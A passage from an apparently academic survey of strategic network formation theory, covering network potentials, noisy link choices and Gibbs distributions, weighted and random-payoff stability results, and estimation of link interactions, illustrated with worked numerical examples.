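So each link must be worth exactly the same to both of its players. Also, if we build a network one link at a time and add up the marginal values, the total must be the same for every order, and this total is the potential.

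Few payoffs pass the first test. On the path Ana–Ben–Carla, for example, the link between Ana and Ben is worth 0.94 to Ana and 0.30 to Ben. Chakrabarti and Gilles therefore define an ordinal network potential, which requires only that a link's two marginal values have the same sign, and prove that it also guarantees a stable network and rules out cycles. The function F above is such a potential. But at c = 1 the same link is worth 0.44 to Ana and −0.20 to Ben, so no ordinal potential exists. Their result for the connections model covers only costs below d − d², where everyone wants every link anyway.

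The function Jackson and Watts use can exist despite such disagreements, because one unwilling player is enough to end a link. With three players and c = 1, every link in every network has a player who would cut it, so minus the number of links works as the function.

Players could also remove the disagreement by sharing what the network produces. Jackson considers the Myerson value, a rule under which players arrive in random order and each receives, on average, what her arrival adds to the total payoff of those already present. Only links among those present count. Both players then always gain the same amount from their link, and Jackson shows that the potential is

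F(g) = Σ v(g, T) · (|T| − 1)!(n − |T|)!/n!, summing over all groups of players T,

where v(g, T) is the total payoff that the members of T would get from the links among themselves. This works for any total payoffs, so a stable network always exists under this rule. For the three-player connections model with d = 0.8 it gives:

| Network | F at c = 0.5 | F at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
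| One link | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Path | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Complete | 0.90 | −0.60 |

At c = 1 the path is stable because the middle player receives a share of what the other two gain from each other. Without this share, the middle player would cut a link.

Chakrabarti and Gilles prove that this is almost the only way to get an exact network potential. If a player without links receives the same payoff whatever the others do, an exact potential exists only when payoffs equal these shares. So exact agreement between the two ends of a link is better understood as the result of a rule for dividing gains than as something to expect in friendships or alliances that nobody designed.

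A further weakness of ordinal potentials is that they govern changes to one link at a time, but in Myerson's game a player can change all the names on her list at once. Chakrabarti and Gilles give a three-player example in which such changes form a cycle. (One payoff in their table breaks the sign condition, but the cycle remains if that payoff is changed.) Player 2 names both of the others throughout. At the start, player 3 names player 1, and player 1 names nobody.

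| Links | Next change | Payoff of the player who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 names both others | from 0 to 1 |
| 12, 13 | 3 names 2 instead of 1 | from −1 to 0 |
| 12, 23 | 1 names nobody | from −2 to −1 |
| 23 | 3 names 1 instead of 2 | from −1 to 0 |

Adding link 12 alone to the empty network would lower player 1's payoff to −5, so a player who changes one link at a time never enters this circle. Exact potentials don't have this problem, because a network payoff has an exact potential if and only if Myerson's game based on it has one.

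### Order-independence when each link has one owner

In Betancourt's setting, each player chooses her own outgoing links, so nobody else has to agree on what a link is worth. A potential must then match the change in a player's payoff whenever she changes one of her outgoing links.

Suppose player i can add link ij and player k can add link kl. If a potential exists, its total change can't depend on who moves first. The value of ij to i plus the value of kl to k afterwards must therefore equal the sum in the opposite order. Rearranged, this says

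mᵢ(ij, g + kl) − mᵢ(ij, g) = mₖ(kl, g + ij) − mₖ(kl, g).

The left side of the equation is the interaction of the two links for player i, and the right side is their interaction for player k. The interaction may be positive or negative and may change sign from one network to another, as long as it has the same value for both players. The equation always holds for two links of the same player.

Betancourt proves that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. We can add the links of g to the empty network in some order and sum each link's marginal value to its owner. The condition implies that swapping two consecutive links does not change this sum. Such swaps can turn any order into any other, so the sum depends only on g, and it is the potential. The trading example fails the condition because links 23 and 34 are complements for player 2 and substitutes for player 3, and these two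 players in effect decide on the links.

Structure values, the amounts a player receives only when a given set of links is complete, give a simpler test for whether a potential exists. Betancourt proved that one exists if and only if every structure has the same value for all players who own a link in it. The potential is then the sum of these common values over all structures in the network. Suppose Ana and Ben each own a link in a structure. If Ana adds the last missing link, the potential must rise by the structure's value to her, and if Ben adds it, by its value to him. The finished network is the same in both cases, so the two values must be equal.

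Players who own no link in a structure can place any value on it. But the theorem's condition is hard to meet when benefits are indirect. Suppose Ana links to Ben, Ben links to Carla, and Ana values the news that reaches her from Carla at 2. Ben owns one of the two links, so he must also gain 2 from his link to Carla whenever Ana links to him, which means he would have to value passing on news as highly as Ana values receiving it.

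### The connections model with side payments

Betancourt notes that most of his results carry over to undirected links under added assumptions such as transferable payoffs. Suppose Ana and Ben can pay each other and keep their link whenever it raises the sum of their payoffs. The pair now decides on the link jointly, so the test becomes whether each structure adds the same amount to the joint value of every link in it.

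For three players it does. The path {12, 23} is worth d² to Ana and to Carla and nothing to Ben, so it adds d² to the joint value of both links. The triangle is worth −2d² to everyone and adds −4d² to each of its three links. The potential is therefore

2(d − c) × (number of links) + d² × (number of two-link paths) − 4d² × (number of triangles).

With d = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the potential is 0 for the empty network, 0.60 for one link, 1.84 for a path and 1.16 for the triangle. It falls by 0.68 from the path to the triangle because the third link lowers the payoff of each of the two players it connects by 0.34.

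With four players the test fails. On the path 1–2–3–4, players 1 and 4 get each other's news from three steps away, which is worth d³ to each. Players 2 and 3 gain nothing from the complete path beyond what they get from parts of it. The complete path therefore adds d³ to the joint value of each end link and nothing to that of the middle link. If the players form the path from one end to the other, the joint values add up to 6(d − c) + 2d² + d³. If they form the middle link last, the sum is only 6(d − c) + 2d². The middle link also connects players 1 and 4, but they neither decide whether to form it nor bear its cost.

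Ignoring everyone more than two steps away would still not produce a potential. A ring of four players with one diagonal link would then add 2d² to the joint value of the diagonal but only d² to the joint value of each of the other four links.

The failure rules out an exact potential, but a stable network can still exist. For four players with side payments, the complete network is stable if c is at most d − d², the star if c is between d − d² and d + d², and the empty network if c is at least d. Without payments, the star would be stable only up to c = d, because the player at its centre loses on every link when c exceeds d.

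### Random meetings and noisy choices

When an exact potential exists, it also describes how often each network occurs if players sometimes make mistakes. In Betancourt's model, players meet at random and the one who can change the link decides whether to do so. The rate at which two players meet may depend on the rest of the network but not on whether that link is present. The decision depends on the change in payoff plus a random shock, from a distribution that makes the probability of having the link after the meeting

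1/(1 + exp(−w·m)),

where m is the link's marginal value and w measures how much payoffs matter compared with noise. At w = 0, the player tosses a coin. As w grows, she almost always does what pays.

Let π(g) be the long-run share of time that the players spend in network g. Suppose the flow between any two networks that differ by one link is the same in both directions:

π(g) × (rate of adding ij) = π(g + ij) × (rate of removing ij).

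The meeting rates cancel, and the probability of adding the link divided by the probability of removing it is exp(w·m). Since m equals the change in the potential Φ, the shares must satisfy

π(g + ij)/π(g) = exp(w[Φ(g + ij) − Φ(g)]).

The distribution with this property is

π(g) = exp(wΦ(g)) / Σ exp(wΦ(h)), summing over all networks h.

Physicists call it a Gibbs distribution. Betancourt proves that flows balance link by link if and only if the game has a potential. As noise disappears, the process spends all its time in the networks with the highest potential.

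These need not be the networks that are best for the players. In Betancourt's trade example, where an offer costs c and a returned offer brings each firm v, the potential is v for each returned pair minus c for each offer. With two firms, c = 2, v = 3 and w = 1, the long-run shares are:

| Offers | Potential | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61% |
| From one firm only, either one | −2 | 17% |
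| From both firms | −1 | 22% |

Each firm earns 1 when they trade and nothing when they don't, yet they trade less than a quarter of the time, because one firm must first make an offer that loses 2 to start trading, while a firm gives up a profit of only 1 to stop. The two losses are equal when v − c = c, so without noise the potential selects trade only if v is above 2c, although trade is profitable whenever v is above c.

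The gap arises because the potential counts the gain v only once but counts both players' costs. The same happens in the mutual-consent games of Chakrabarti and Gilles in which players pay for every offer, accepted or not. If the benefits have an exact potential, the game still has one after these costs are added, even if the two players pay different amounts. But a network that maximises this potential may leave out links that both players want.

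### Exponential random graphs and large networks

Statisticians already used distributions of this form, called exponential random graph models, in which the exponent is a weighted sum of features of the network, such as its numbers of links and triangles. According to Betancourt, Angelo Mele's *A Structural Model of Dense Network Formation* (2017) derived a class of these models from the choices of players who meet at random. Mele also showed that without shocks the process settles in a Nash equilibrium with probability one. Betancourt's theorem extends the derivation to every such model, because any function of the network can serve as a potential for suitably chosen payoffs. Researchers can therefore judge a statistical model by whether the payoffs it implies are believable.

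The sum in the denominator runs over all networks, of which there are 2³⁸⁰ for 20 players with directed links. For very large networks Mele found a way round it, which Betancourt generalises to payoffs built from a few recurring patterns. Let ρ be the density, meaning the share of possible links that exist. If every pattern of more than one link has a positive value, the typical density is the one that maximises

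w × (the potential at density ρ, per possible link) − ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The last two terms, called the entropy, measure how many networks have density ρ. Far more networks have about half of all links than have very few or nearly all, so random changes pull the density towards one half, while payoffs may pull it elsewhere. Mele shows that this description can fail when patterns have negative values, so although a potential allows links to be substitutes, the shortcut for large networks relies on complements.

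### Where density jumps and where it doesn't

A small change in payoffs can move the maximum of this expression to a very different density. Betancourt calls such a jump a phase transition, after the physics term for a sudden change of state.

To see how it happens, suppose each of N firms pays c for an offer, and each chain of offers from i to j to k brings a/N to i and to j. At density ρ, a further offer by firm i completes about ρN chains as their first link and another ρN as their second, so it is worth 2aρ − c. With w = 1 and a = c = 3, the densities consistent with firms' own choices are the solutions of

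ρ = 1/(1 + exp(3 − 6ρ)),

which are 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. The lowest maximises the expression if a is slightly below 3, and the highest if a is slightly above, so the typical density jumps from 0.07 to 0.93. Each offer makes many others more valuable, and those in turn support the first.

Longer chains can make network density jump even when links are free. Betancourt considers supply chains that pay each participating firm only when they are complete. With chains of five firms, the density rises smoothly from one half as the payoff grows, but with seven it jumps. For w = 1, by the formula, the jump occurs at a payoff of about 0.69, where the density goes from 0.55 to 0.97. Incentives alone can't explain the jump, because without noise the complete network is the only equilibrium at any positive payoff. Below the jump, a firm's offer is unlikely to be part of a complete chain, so the shocks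 mostly determine whether the firm makes it.

Betancourt's main illustration is the trade example, where he concludes that the density jumps at v = 2c even with noise. That conclusion is mistaken. The potential is a sum of separate terms, one for each pair of firms, so what one pair does has no effect on any other pair. Each pair follows the same four-state distribution as the two firms above, and in a large market the density is simply the average over many independent pairs. It changes smoothly with v. With w = 1 and c = 3, the values Betancourt uses in his figure, the two calculations compare as follows:

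| v | Density from the large-network formula | Exact density |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 6 | jump from 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The formula goes wrong because it treats the two offers within a pair as independent, so both exist with probability ρ². At v = 6 this gives 25%, but the true figure is 48%. The formula does not have this problem with chains, because their links join different pairs of firms. In the trade example, a real jump occurs only in the limit as noise goes to zero, when the network that maximises the potential changes from empty to complete.

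The same correction applies to Betancourt's extension, in which firms are located around a circle and the cost of an offer is proportional to distance. Betancourt finds that firms trade heavily within a certain radius and that trade falls abruptly beyond it. With noise, trade falls off gradually around the distance at which an offer costs v/2.

### A threshold for friends of friends

A jump can also come from equilibrium behaviour in a large group. Golub and Livne (2010), in *Strategic Random Networks*, model people who meet for the first time, such as new business students. They choose how much to socialise, which affects how likely they are to form friendships, but they can't choose whom to befriend. A friend is worth v₁ and a friend of a friend is worth less, v₂. Socialising enough to expect x friends lowers a person's payoff by cx²/2.

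If everyone else expects D friends, and D is small compared with the group, Ana can expect about xD friends of friends. Her payoff is then v₁x + v₂xD − cx²/2, which is highest at x = (v₁ + v₂D)/c. When everybody behaves alike, x equals D, and

D = v₁/(c − v₂).

This works only if v₂ is below c. If v₂ is above c, each person's socialising makes it worthwhile for the others to socialise more, until their friends of friends begin to overlap. With n people, the number of friends each person has then settles near √(n·log(v₂/c)), which doesn't depend on v₁.

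For example, let v₁ = 2 and c = 1. At v₂ = 0.9, people have about 20 friends whether the group has ten thousand members or a million. At v₂ = 1.1, they have about 31 in the smaller group and 309 in the larger. Golub and Livne prove that the network is fragmented below the threshold, and that above it a path of at most three links connects any two people. They suggest this is one reason social networking sites had such large effects despite being a modest technical advance. By displaying friends of friends, the sites may have pushed v₂ past the threshold.

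The best common level of socialising also jumps, but at half the threshold. A planner counts the benefit of Ana's friendships to her friends as well as to her, and so counts the value of friends of friends twice. At v₂ = 0.6, people in a group of ten thousand have 5 friends in equilibrium, whereas about 43 would be best. The ratio is the same in the trade example, where trade is worthwhile from v = c but gives a higher potential only from v = 2c.

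The sign of the interaction depends on density here too. When others socialise more, each of Ana's friends gives her more friends of friends, but she is also more likely to reach the same person through several friends. In equilibrium the first effect is stronger as long as v₂ is below about 2.7c. Above that, more socialising by others reduces Ana's incentive to socialise.

Golub and Livne's jump is smaller than Betancourt's. Even above the threshold, a person's number of friends grows only with the square root of the population, so the share of possible links that exist goes to zero. In Betancourt's large networks, that share stays fixed.

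### Research alliances between competing firms

Firms that form research alliances benefit from their partners' efforts but compete with every other firm. König, Hsieh and Liu, in *Network Formation with Local Complements and Global Substitutes*, combine both effects in a model where firms choose their efforts and their links. They show that the long-run distribution is again a Gibbs distribution.

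Hiller's congestion payoff has the same two features, and it shows why a potential can exist despite them. With efforts xᵢ, λ for the help from neighbours and γ for the congestion, the potential is

Σ [αxᵢ − ½(β + γ)xᵢ²] + λ Σ xᵢxⱼ over linked pairs − γ Σ xᵢxⱼ over all pairs − c × (number of links).

If player i changes her effort, this function changes by exactly as much as her payoff. If i and j form a link while efforts stay fixed, it changes by λxᵢxⱼ − c, which is what each of them gains. The gain is the same for both, even when their efforts differ, because the link's benefit depends on the product of those efforts. The congestion term is also symmetric, since each player in a pair loses γxᵢxⱼ from the other's presence.

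For given efforts, each link then forms independently of the others, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w(λxᵢxⱼ − c))). Links therefore affect one another only through efforts. With λ = 1, c = 1.5 and w = 2, two firms that each make an effort of 1 are linked 27% of the time. If one raises its effort to 2, they are linked 73% of the time.

König and colleagues report that their model is consistent with observed networks and that the Gibbs distribution makes it convenient to estimate, even when the network is large. They use it to study firm exits, mergers and subsidies in networks of research alliances. These applications need a model in which links can change. When a firm exits, for example, its partners lose the benefit of its research while every remaining firm faces less competition, and all of them may then choose new efforts and new partners.

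## Weighted links and random payoffs: existence without sign conditions

Players rarely agree closely enough on what links are worth for an exact potential to exist. Two other approaches require neither this agreement nor a fixed sign for the effect of one link on the value of another. One is to let links vary in strength, and the other is to draw payoffs at random and calculate how often a stable network exists.

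### Links of any strength

In a weighted network, each link has a weight between 0 (absent) and 1 (full strength), such as the share of their free time that two friends spend together. The network is pairwise stable if no player gains by lowering the weight of one of her links and no two players both gain by raising the weight of the link between them. Philippe Bich and Lisa Morhaim prove in *On the Existence of Pairwise Stable Weighted Networks* that such a network exists if payoffs are continuous and quasiconcave in each link. Quasiconcavity means that a player's payoff never falls and then rises again as one weight goes from 0 to 1 with the others fixed.

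A stable network may not exist if either condition fails, even with two players and one link. Suppose player 1 dislikes half-hearted collaboration and gets |x − 1/3| from a link of weight x, while player 2 gets 1/3 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1/3 and 2/3 at x = 1, with straight lines in between. At 0, both players gain by moving to 1. At any weight above 1/3, player 2 gains by cutting back to 1/3, and at any positive weight up to 1/3, player 1 gains by cutting back to 0. For an example without continuity, suppose instead that both players get −x from any positive weight x but −1 from no link. Each player then gains by reducing any positive weight to a smaller positive one, and at 0 both gain by forming a link of positive weight below 1.

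### Why signs play no part in the proof

With a single link, the proof is easy. Each player's payoff peaks at some link weight, and the smaller of the two weights is stable because the player who prefers it refuses any increase and neither player wants a decrease.

With several links, Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee a fixed point of the map from each network to the list of these lower peaks. The theorem requires a continuous map from a cube to itself, and this map can jump. For example, suppose Ana gets x(y − ½) from a link of weight x with Ben, where y is the weight of her link with Carla. Her best x is 0 when y is just below ½ and 1 when y is just above ½.

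Bich and Morhaim therefore work with improvements instead of best choices. For each weighted network g, let Φ(g) be the set of networks that the players can reach by changing one link in a way they want. A network g is stable if Φ(g) is empty.

1. If a change raises the payoffs of those who make it at g, nearly the same change does so at every network close to g, because payoffs are continuous.
2. g is never an average of networks in Φ(g). If it were, some of these networks would have a higher weight than g on a certain link and others a lower weight on the same link. Both players want the increase, and at least one of them, say Ana, wants the decrease. Ana would then prefer both a higher and a lower weight to the present one, which quasiconcavity rules out.
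3. By a theorem of Nicholas Yannelis and N. D. Prabhakar, a map with these two properties must be empty at some network.

Only the second step uses the shape of payoffs, and it compares different weights of one link, holding the rest of the network fixed. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether other links make that link more or less valuable.

In the proof, two players strengthen their link only if both strictly gain. The resulting network is stable in a weak sense, since one player may want a stronger link while the other is indifferent. Under Jackson and Wolinsky's definition, those two would strengthen their link. To get stability under that definition, Bich and Morhaim assume strict quasiconcavity, which rules out flat stretches in the payoff.

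Their theorem also applies when players choose actions as well as links. For example, it covers a public-good model by Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton in which a neighbour's effort substitutes for one's own.

### Hellmann's example with weighted links

Any payoff on ordinary networks can be extended to weighted ones by multiplying the value of each structure by the weights of its links:

uᵢ = Σ Vᵢ(S) × (product of the weights of the links in S), summing over all sets of links S.

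This payoff is linear in each weight, so it is continuous and quasiconcave whatever the signs of the structure values. Every network formation game therefore has a weakly stable network once links can have any weight.

That includes Hellmann's three-player example, in which all links are substitutes and no ordinary network is stable. Let x, y and z be the weights of links 12, 13 and 23. The marginal values per unit of weight are:

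| Link | Value to the more reluctant player | Value to the other player |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Ben: 2 − 3y − z − yz | Ana: 2 − y − z − yz |
| 13 | Ana: 2 − x − 3z − xz | Carla: 2 − x − z − xz |
| 23 | Carla: 2 − 3x − y − xy | Ben: 2 − x − y − xy |

If all three weights equal w, each link is worth 2 − 4w − w² to its more reluctant player, which is zero at w = √6 − 2, or about 0.45. At that weight, the other player values the link at 2 − 2w − w², or about 0.90, and would like to increase it, but the more reluctant player would gain nothing from an increase. This is the only weakly stable network.

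It is not stable under Jackson and Wolinsky's definition, but a small additional cost removes the indifference. If a link of weight w costs each of its two players a further 0.05w², the stable weight falls to 0.44, and any increase would make the reluctant player worse off.

The theorem doesn't imply that players would reach this network. Suppose they are at w = √6 − 2 and the weight of link 12 rises by 0.01 while that of link 13 falls by 0.01. Link 12 is now worth about 0.03 to Ben, so he wants to strengthen it further, and link 13 is worth about −0.01 to Ana, so she wants to weaken it further. If weights move gradually in the direction the reluctant players want, small deviations like this one grow.

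### What a fractional link can mean

A weight can stand for time, money, the size of a debt or the strength of a friendship. Bich and Morhaim also discuss a more specific interpretation, in which the weight is the probability that the link is active, independently of the other links. This interpretation fits the linear extension, because the extended payoff is then the expected payoff.

Stability does not ensure that players do well in Hellmann's example. In the stable outcome, the network is empty 17% of the time and complete 9% of the time, and each player's expected payoff is about 1.15. If the players instead went round the original cycle and spent equal time in each of its six networks, they would average 1.67, because the cycle avoids both the empty and the complete network.

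Players must also accept the network that results once chance has decided which links are active. It is one of the eight ordinary networks, and in each of these at least one player wants to make a change. This is less of a problem if the links are daily meetings between colleagues than if they are treaties between countries.

If weights are shares of time, the payoff need not be linear. Half an hour with a friend may bring most of the news that an hour would. Such a payoff is concave, so the theorem still applies. It may not apply if a link takes a lot of time before it brings any benefit, since the payoff then falls before it rises.

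### An odd number of stable networks

Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that almost all finite games have an odd number of Nash equilibria when players can randomise. *Network formation and pairwise stability* (Bich and Fixary, 2022) shows that the number of stable weighted networks is also generically odd for large classes of polynomial payoffs, meaning that exceptions occur only for special values of the payoffs' coefficients. *Oddness of the number of Nash equilibria* (Bich and Fixary, 2024) extends Wilson's result to other games with polynomial payoffs.

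They derive this from the shape of the set of all pairs of a payoff and a network that is stable under it. If every link only lowers payoffs, the empty network is the only stable one. Roughly, as payoffs change gradually from there, stable networks appear and disappear two at a time, so their number stays odd.

Three of the earlier three-player examples, extended linearly, fit the pattern when we count weakly stable networks:

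| Payoff | Stable ordinary networks | Weakly stable weighted networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hellmann's substitutes | 0 | 1: all weights 0.45 |
| Public good, c = 6 | 2: empty and complete | 3: these two, and all weights 0.5 |
| Connections model, d = 0.8, c = 0.5 | 3: the paths | 7: the paths; all weights 0.79; and three networks with one full link and two of weight 0.47 |

The additional networks can be fragile. In the third network of the public-good example, every weight is 0.5 and all players are indifferent about all links. If all weights rise slightly, everyone wants full links, and if they fall slightly, nobody wants any.

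### Limited time and larger groups

*A Unified Framework for Weighted Hypergraphic Networks and Fractional Matching* (Castera, Fixary and Laraki, 2026) allows for limits on people's time and for activities that involve more than two people. In a hypergraph, a link can join any number of players. Each link has a maximum weight, and each player has a budget for the total weight of her links. A network is stable if no member of a link gains by lowering its weight and no group whose budgets allow a higher weight on their link would unanimously gain from raising it. Continuity and quasiconcavity of payoffs in each link's weight again guarantee that a stable network exists.

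When players have budgets, however, checking one link at a time is a weak test of stability. Suppose each player has one unit of time. Ana values time with Carla at 2 and with Ben at 1. Ben and Carla both value time with Ana at 2 and with each other at 1. If Ana spends all her time with Ben, the network is stable, although Ana and Carla would both rather be together. They can't add time together because Ana has none left.

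Castera and colleagues therefore define full stability, which lets players cut several links at once and lets those who strengthen a link reduce their other links at the same time. This is close to the usual test in matching theory, where two people may leave their partners for each other. Fully stable networks need not exist, even without budgets. In one example the only possible links are 12 and 23, and the payoffs are

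- Ana: −x₁₂ − 2x₂₃
- Ben: 2x₁₂ + x₂₃
- Carla: x₂₃

Ana dislikes her link with Ben but dislikes his link with Carla twice as much. When only Ben and Carla are linked, Ana offers Ben a full link if he drops his link with Carla. This raises Ana's payoff from −2 to −1 and Ben's from 1 to 2. Ben and Carla then restore their link, Ana cuts hers with Ben, and the network is back where it started.

This cycle comes from the externality of Ben and Carla's link on Ana, which affects her choices once players can make one link conditional on another. Neither complements nor substitutes cause it, because the interaction between the two links is zero for every player.

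A stable network may not exist even without externalities. In a second example, every player has one unit of time and cares only about her own links. Ana most wants to spend it with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ana. If a link's value were proportional to the time spent on it, all three could split their time equally and nobody would want to change this. In the example, however, a player's favourite link is worth 1.25 at full time but only 0.25 at half time, and her other link is worth 1 and 0.5. Splitting time gives each player 0.75, so any two would rather be together full time. The third can then always lure one of them away.

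Castera and colleagues show that stable networks exist in two cases. Without budgets, it is enough that payoffs are continuous, quasiconcave and a sum of separate terms for each link, and that links between others never lower an agent's payoff. With budgets, payoffs must also be concave and the market must have two sides, such as doctors and hospitals. One side proposes how to divide its time, the other cuts back some of the proposals, and nobody can later raise a link that the other side has cut. This procedure converges to a fully stable network, though it may take infinitely many steps.

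When payoffs are a sum of separate terms, links do not interact, so these two results have little bearing on payoffs like those in the connections model. Castera and colleagues leave open whether separability is necessary when there are no budgets and no harmful externalities, whether the result with budgets extends beyond two-sided markets, and whether some procedure always finishes in finite time.

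### Stability against small mistakes

Some networks are stable only because a player is exactly indifferent. Fixary, Castera and Laraki (2026), in *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games*, look for networks that remain stable when weights deviate slightly. In one of their examples, Ana never wants a joint project with Carla, and she is indifferent about one with Ben as long as she has none with Carla. Any weight on the project with Ben is then stable. But if Ana has even a slight involvement with Carla, the project with Ben makes her worse off, so only the empty network remains stable under slight deviations.

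One version of the test requires every weight to stay slightly above zero and every player to leave a little of her budget unused. Fixary and colleagues prove that a network passing this version exists under continuity and quasiconcavity alone. Another version keeps a link's weight fixed and lets the other weights vary. If Ana gives all her time to Ben, an accidental minute with Carla puts her over budget. Because of this budget problem, two natural definitions of the second version can rule out every network, even when payoffs are linear.

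A third definition avoids this by using the time available in the original network. Fixary and colleagues prove existence under this definition when each player always weakly wants more of a given link or always weakly wants less, whatever the other weights are. This is another sign condition, and the connections model violates it whenever adding one link makes a player stop wanting another. Hellmann's example also violates it, but its weights of 0.45 pass both tests because they lie strictly between 0 and 1.

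### Payoffs drawn at random

In the probabilistic approach, links are again either present or absent. *The Expected Number of Pairwise Stable Networks* (Herings, Predtetchinski and Seel, 2026) draws each player's payoff in each network independently from the same continuous distribution. Stability depends only on the ranking of payoffs, so we can assume that the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1.

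Consider a network in which players i and j get vᵢ and vⱼ. If they have a link, both must prefer this network to the one without it, which has probability vᵢvⱼ. If they have no link, at least one of them must prefer this network to the one with it, which has probability vᵢ + vⱼ − vᵢvⱼ. When we add up over all networks, each pair contributes the sum of the two probabilities, vᵢ + vⱼ. The expected number of stable networks is therefore the average of

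the product of (vᵢ + vⱼ) over all pairs of players,

where each v is uniform between 0 and 1. For three players this is 5/4. Herings and colleagues calculate it for up to seven:

| Players | Possible networks | Expected number that are stable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.25 | 16% |
| 4 | 64 | 2.21 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 6.00 | 0.59% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 26.3 | 0.080% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 193.6 | 0.009% |

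For n players the expected number grows like

2^(n(n−1)/2) × (2/(n + 1))^n,

multiplied by a factor that, for large n, lies between about 1.65 and 2.72. The first term is the number of networks, and the second governs the share that are stable. For ten players, the bounds of Herings and colleagues give between 2.0 and 3.6 million stable networks out of 35 trillion.

The share falls slowly enough because each player compares all the alternatives with the same current payoff. For the complete network to be stable, for example, each player must prefer it to the n − 1 networks that each lack one of her links. Her current payoff is the highest of these n random payoffs with probability 1/n, so the complete network is stable with probability 1/n^n. Networks with fewer links are more likely to be stable, because a player can cut a link alone but both players must agree to add one. With three players,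 the empty network is stable 46% of the time and the complete one 4% of the time.

A large average doesn't guarantee existence, because a few draws of the payoffs might produce huge numbers of stable networks while most produce none. Herings and colleagues rule this out by comparing networks in pairs. Two networks that differ by one link are never both stable, apart from ties. If they differ by two links, one being stable makes the other more likely to be stable, because both have to beat the same two networks in between. If they differ by three or more, whether one is stable is independent of whether the other is. Almost all pairs differ by three or more links when n is large, so the number of stable networks is rarely far from its average.

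By Chebyshev's inequality, their bound on the variance also implies that the probability that no stable network exists is at most 35% with eight players, 2.6% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

### Random payoffs and structured ones

When payoffs are random and independent, the interaction between two links is as likely to be positive as negative. Adding a third link replaces all four payoffs used to calculate that interaction, so its sign changes half the time. A stable network still almost always exists when there are many players, so sign changes do not in general make existence unlikely.

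But independence is a strange assumption about networks. If two strangers become friends, Ana gets a new payoff unrelated to her old one. With so many independent draws, some networks suit nearly everybody and are therefore stable. In the connections model, by contrast, a distant link barely changes Ana's payoff, and one player's gain from a link often brings a predictable loss to another.

Structure in the payoffs can raise or lower the number of stable networks. If links do not interact and no player is indifferent, exactly one network is stable for any number of players, the one containing every link that both of its players want. If payoffs are random but all players get the same payoff in each network, that common payoff is a potential, so a stable network always exists. With seven players, there are then 95,325 stable networks on average, compared with 194 when players' payoffs are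 independent.

The trading example of Jackson and Watts has no stable network with four players or with four thousand. Slightly different payoffs would not change this, because every change the players make to the network brings a strict gain. When payoffs are independent, cases with no stable network become vanishingly rare as the number of players grows, but this result does not show how common they are when payoffs come from trade, friendship or research.

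Herings and colleagues suggest studying payoffs that are correlated across players, or giving each player a random value in the connections and co-author models. They cite numerical evidence from Herings and Zhan that the connections model with unequal values also has many stable networks.

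## Estimating link interactions when many networks are stable

In the models so far, we knew the payoffs and asked which networks were stable. Researchers who study real networks can observe the links and some characteristics of the players, but not the payoffs. They have to infer from the links whether one link makes another more or less attractive.

Gao and Li (2026), in *Single-Network Finite-Sample Inference in Strategic Network Formation Models*, use a simple equation for this. Players i and j are linked if

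β·Zᵢⱼ + γ·Xᵢⱼ ≥ εᵢⱼ.

Zᵢⱼ is an observed characteristic of the pair, such as whether they are in the same class at school. Xᵢⱼ describes the links around them, such as the number of friends they have in common, and εᵢⱼ is a random shock that researchers can't observe. The left-hand side, which we can call the link's index, is the pair's joint gain, since the model lets the two pay each other. Common friends make a link more attractive if γ is positive and less attractive if it is negative.

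An ordinary regression of links on common friends would give the wrong γ, because the number of common friends also depends on the shocks. Suppose Ben and Carla are friends, and Ana and Ben happen to get on well. Once Ana and Ben become friends, Ana and Carla have a common friend, which makes a link between them more likely if γ is positive. If that link forms, Carla becomes a common friend of Ana and Ben. The regression would then attribute part of Ana and Ben's friendship to Carla, when it formed because they get on well.

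The same shocks may also allow several stable networks, or none, so the model doesn't determine how likely the observed network is. Some researchers avoid this problem by assuming a particular formation process, such as the random meetings in Mele's model. But a single network provides little evidence for or against such an assumption.

### Two links and the outcomes they allow

Suppose there are only two possible links. The first is worth a to the pair who decide on it if the second is absent, and the second is worth b if the first is absent. Each link changes the value of the other by 1 or −1. More than one outcome, or none, is stable in these cases:

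| Effect of the other link | Values of a and b | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for both links | both between −1 and 0 | no links, or both |
| −1 for both links | both between 0 and 1 | the first link alone, or the second alone |
| 1 for the first link, −1 for the second | a between −1 and 0, b between 0 and 1 | none |

For all other values of a and b, exactly one outcome is stable. When several outcomes are stable, they therefore differ in how many links form if the links are complements, and in which link forms if they are substitutes. *Indirect Inference in Incomplete and Partially Identified Econometric Models* (Li and Henry, 2026) gives the example of two firms that may enter a market. If there is room for only one, either firm could enter.

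Suppose a and b are independent and logistic, so each is below x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Each case in the table then has a probability of 5.3%. If the links are complements, both form between 48.1% and 53.4% of the time, depending on which outcome the players settle on when two are stable. If the links are substitutes, exactly one forms 67.8% of the time whichever outcome the players settle on, but the probability that only the first link forms ranges from 31.2% to 36.6%.

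### Bounds from the smallest and largest stable networks

Miyauchi used Tarski's theorem to prove that if no link lowers the value of another, there is a smallest and a largest stable network for any given shocks. Both are easy to compute. Adding wanted links to the empty network gives the smallest, and cutting unwanted links from the complete network gives the largest.

Some statistics, such as the number of links or triangles, never fall when links are added. Such a statistic lies between its values in the smallest and largest stable networks, whichever stable network the players reach. Averaging these two values over many simulated shocks gives lower and upper bounds to compare with the data. In the example with two complements, the average number of links must be between 1.23 and 1.34. If the observed average across many such cases were 1.5, we could rule out an effect of 1, given the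 assumed distribution of a and b.

These computations remain feasible in very large networks. Gao and Li use the first to simulate networks of 10,000 people, with almost 50 million possible links. When links are substitutes, the same procedure can alternate forever between no links and all links, as in Hellmann's three-player example.

Miyauchi applied the lattice approach to friendships among American students in the Add Health survey. A model that left out a preference for clustering (friendships among people who share friends) overestimated the preference for friends of the same race. Students of the same race may become friends because they already have friends in common, but a model without clustering attributes the friendship to race.

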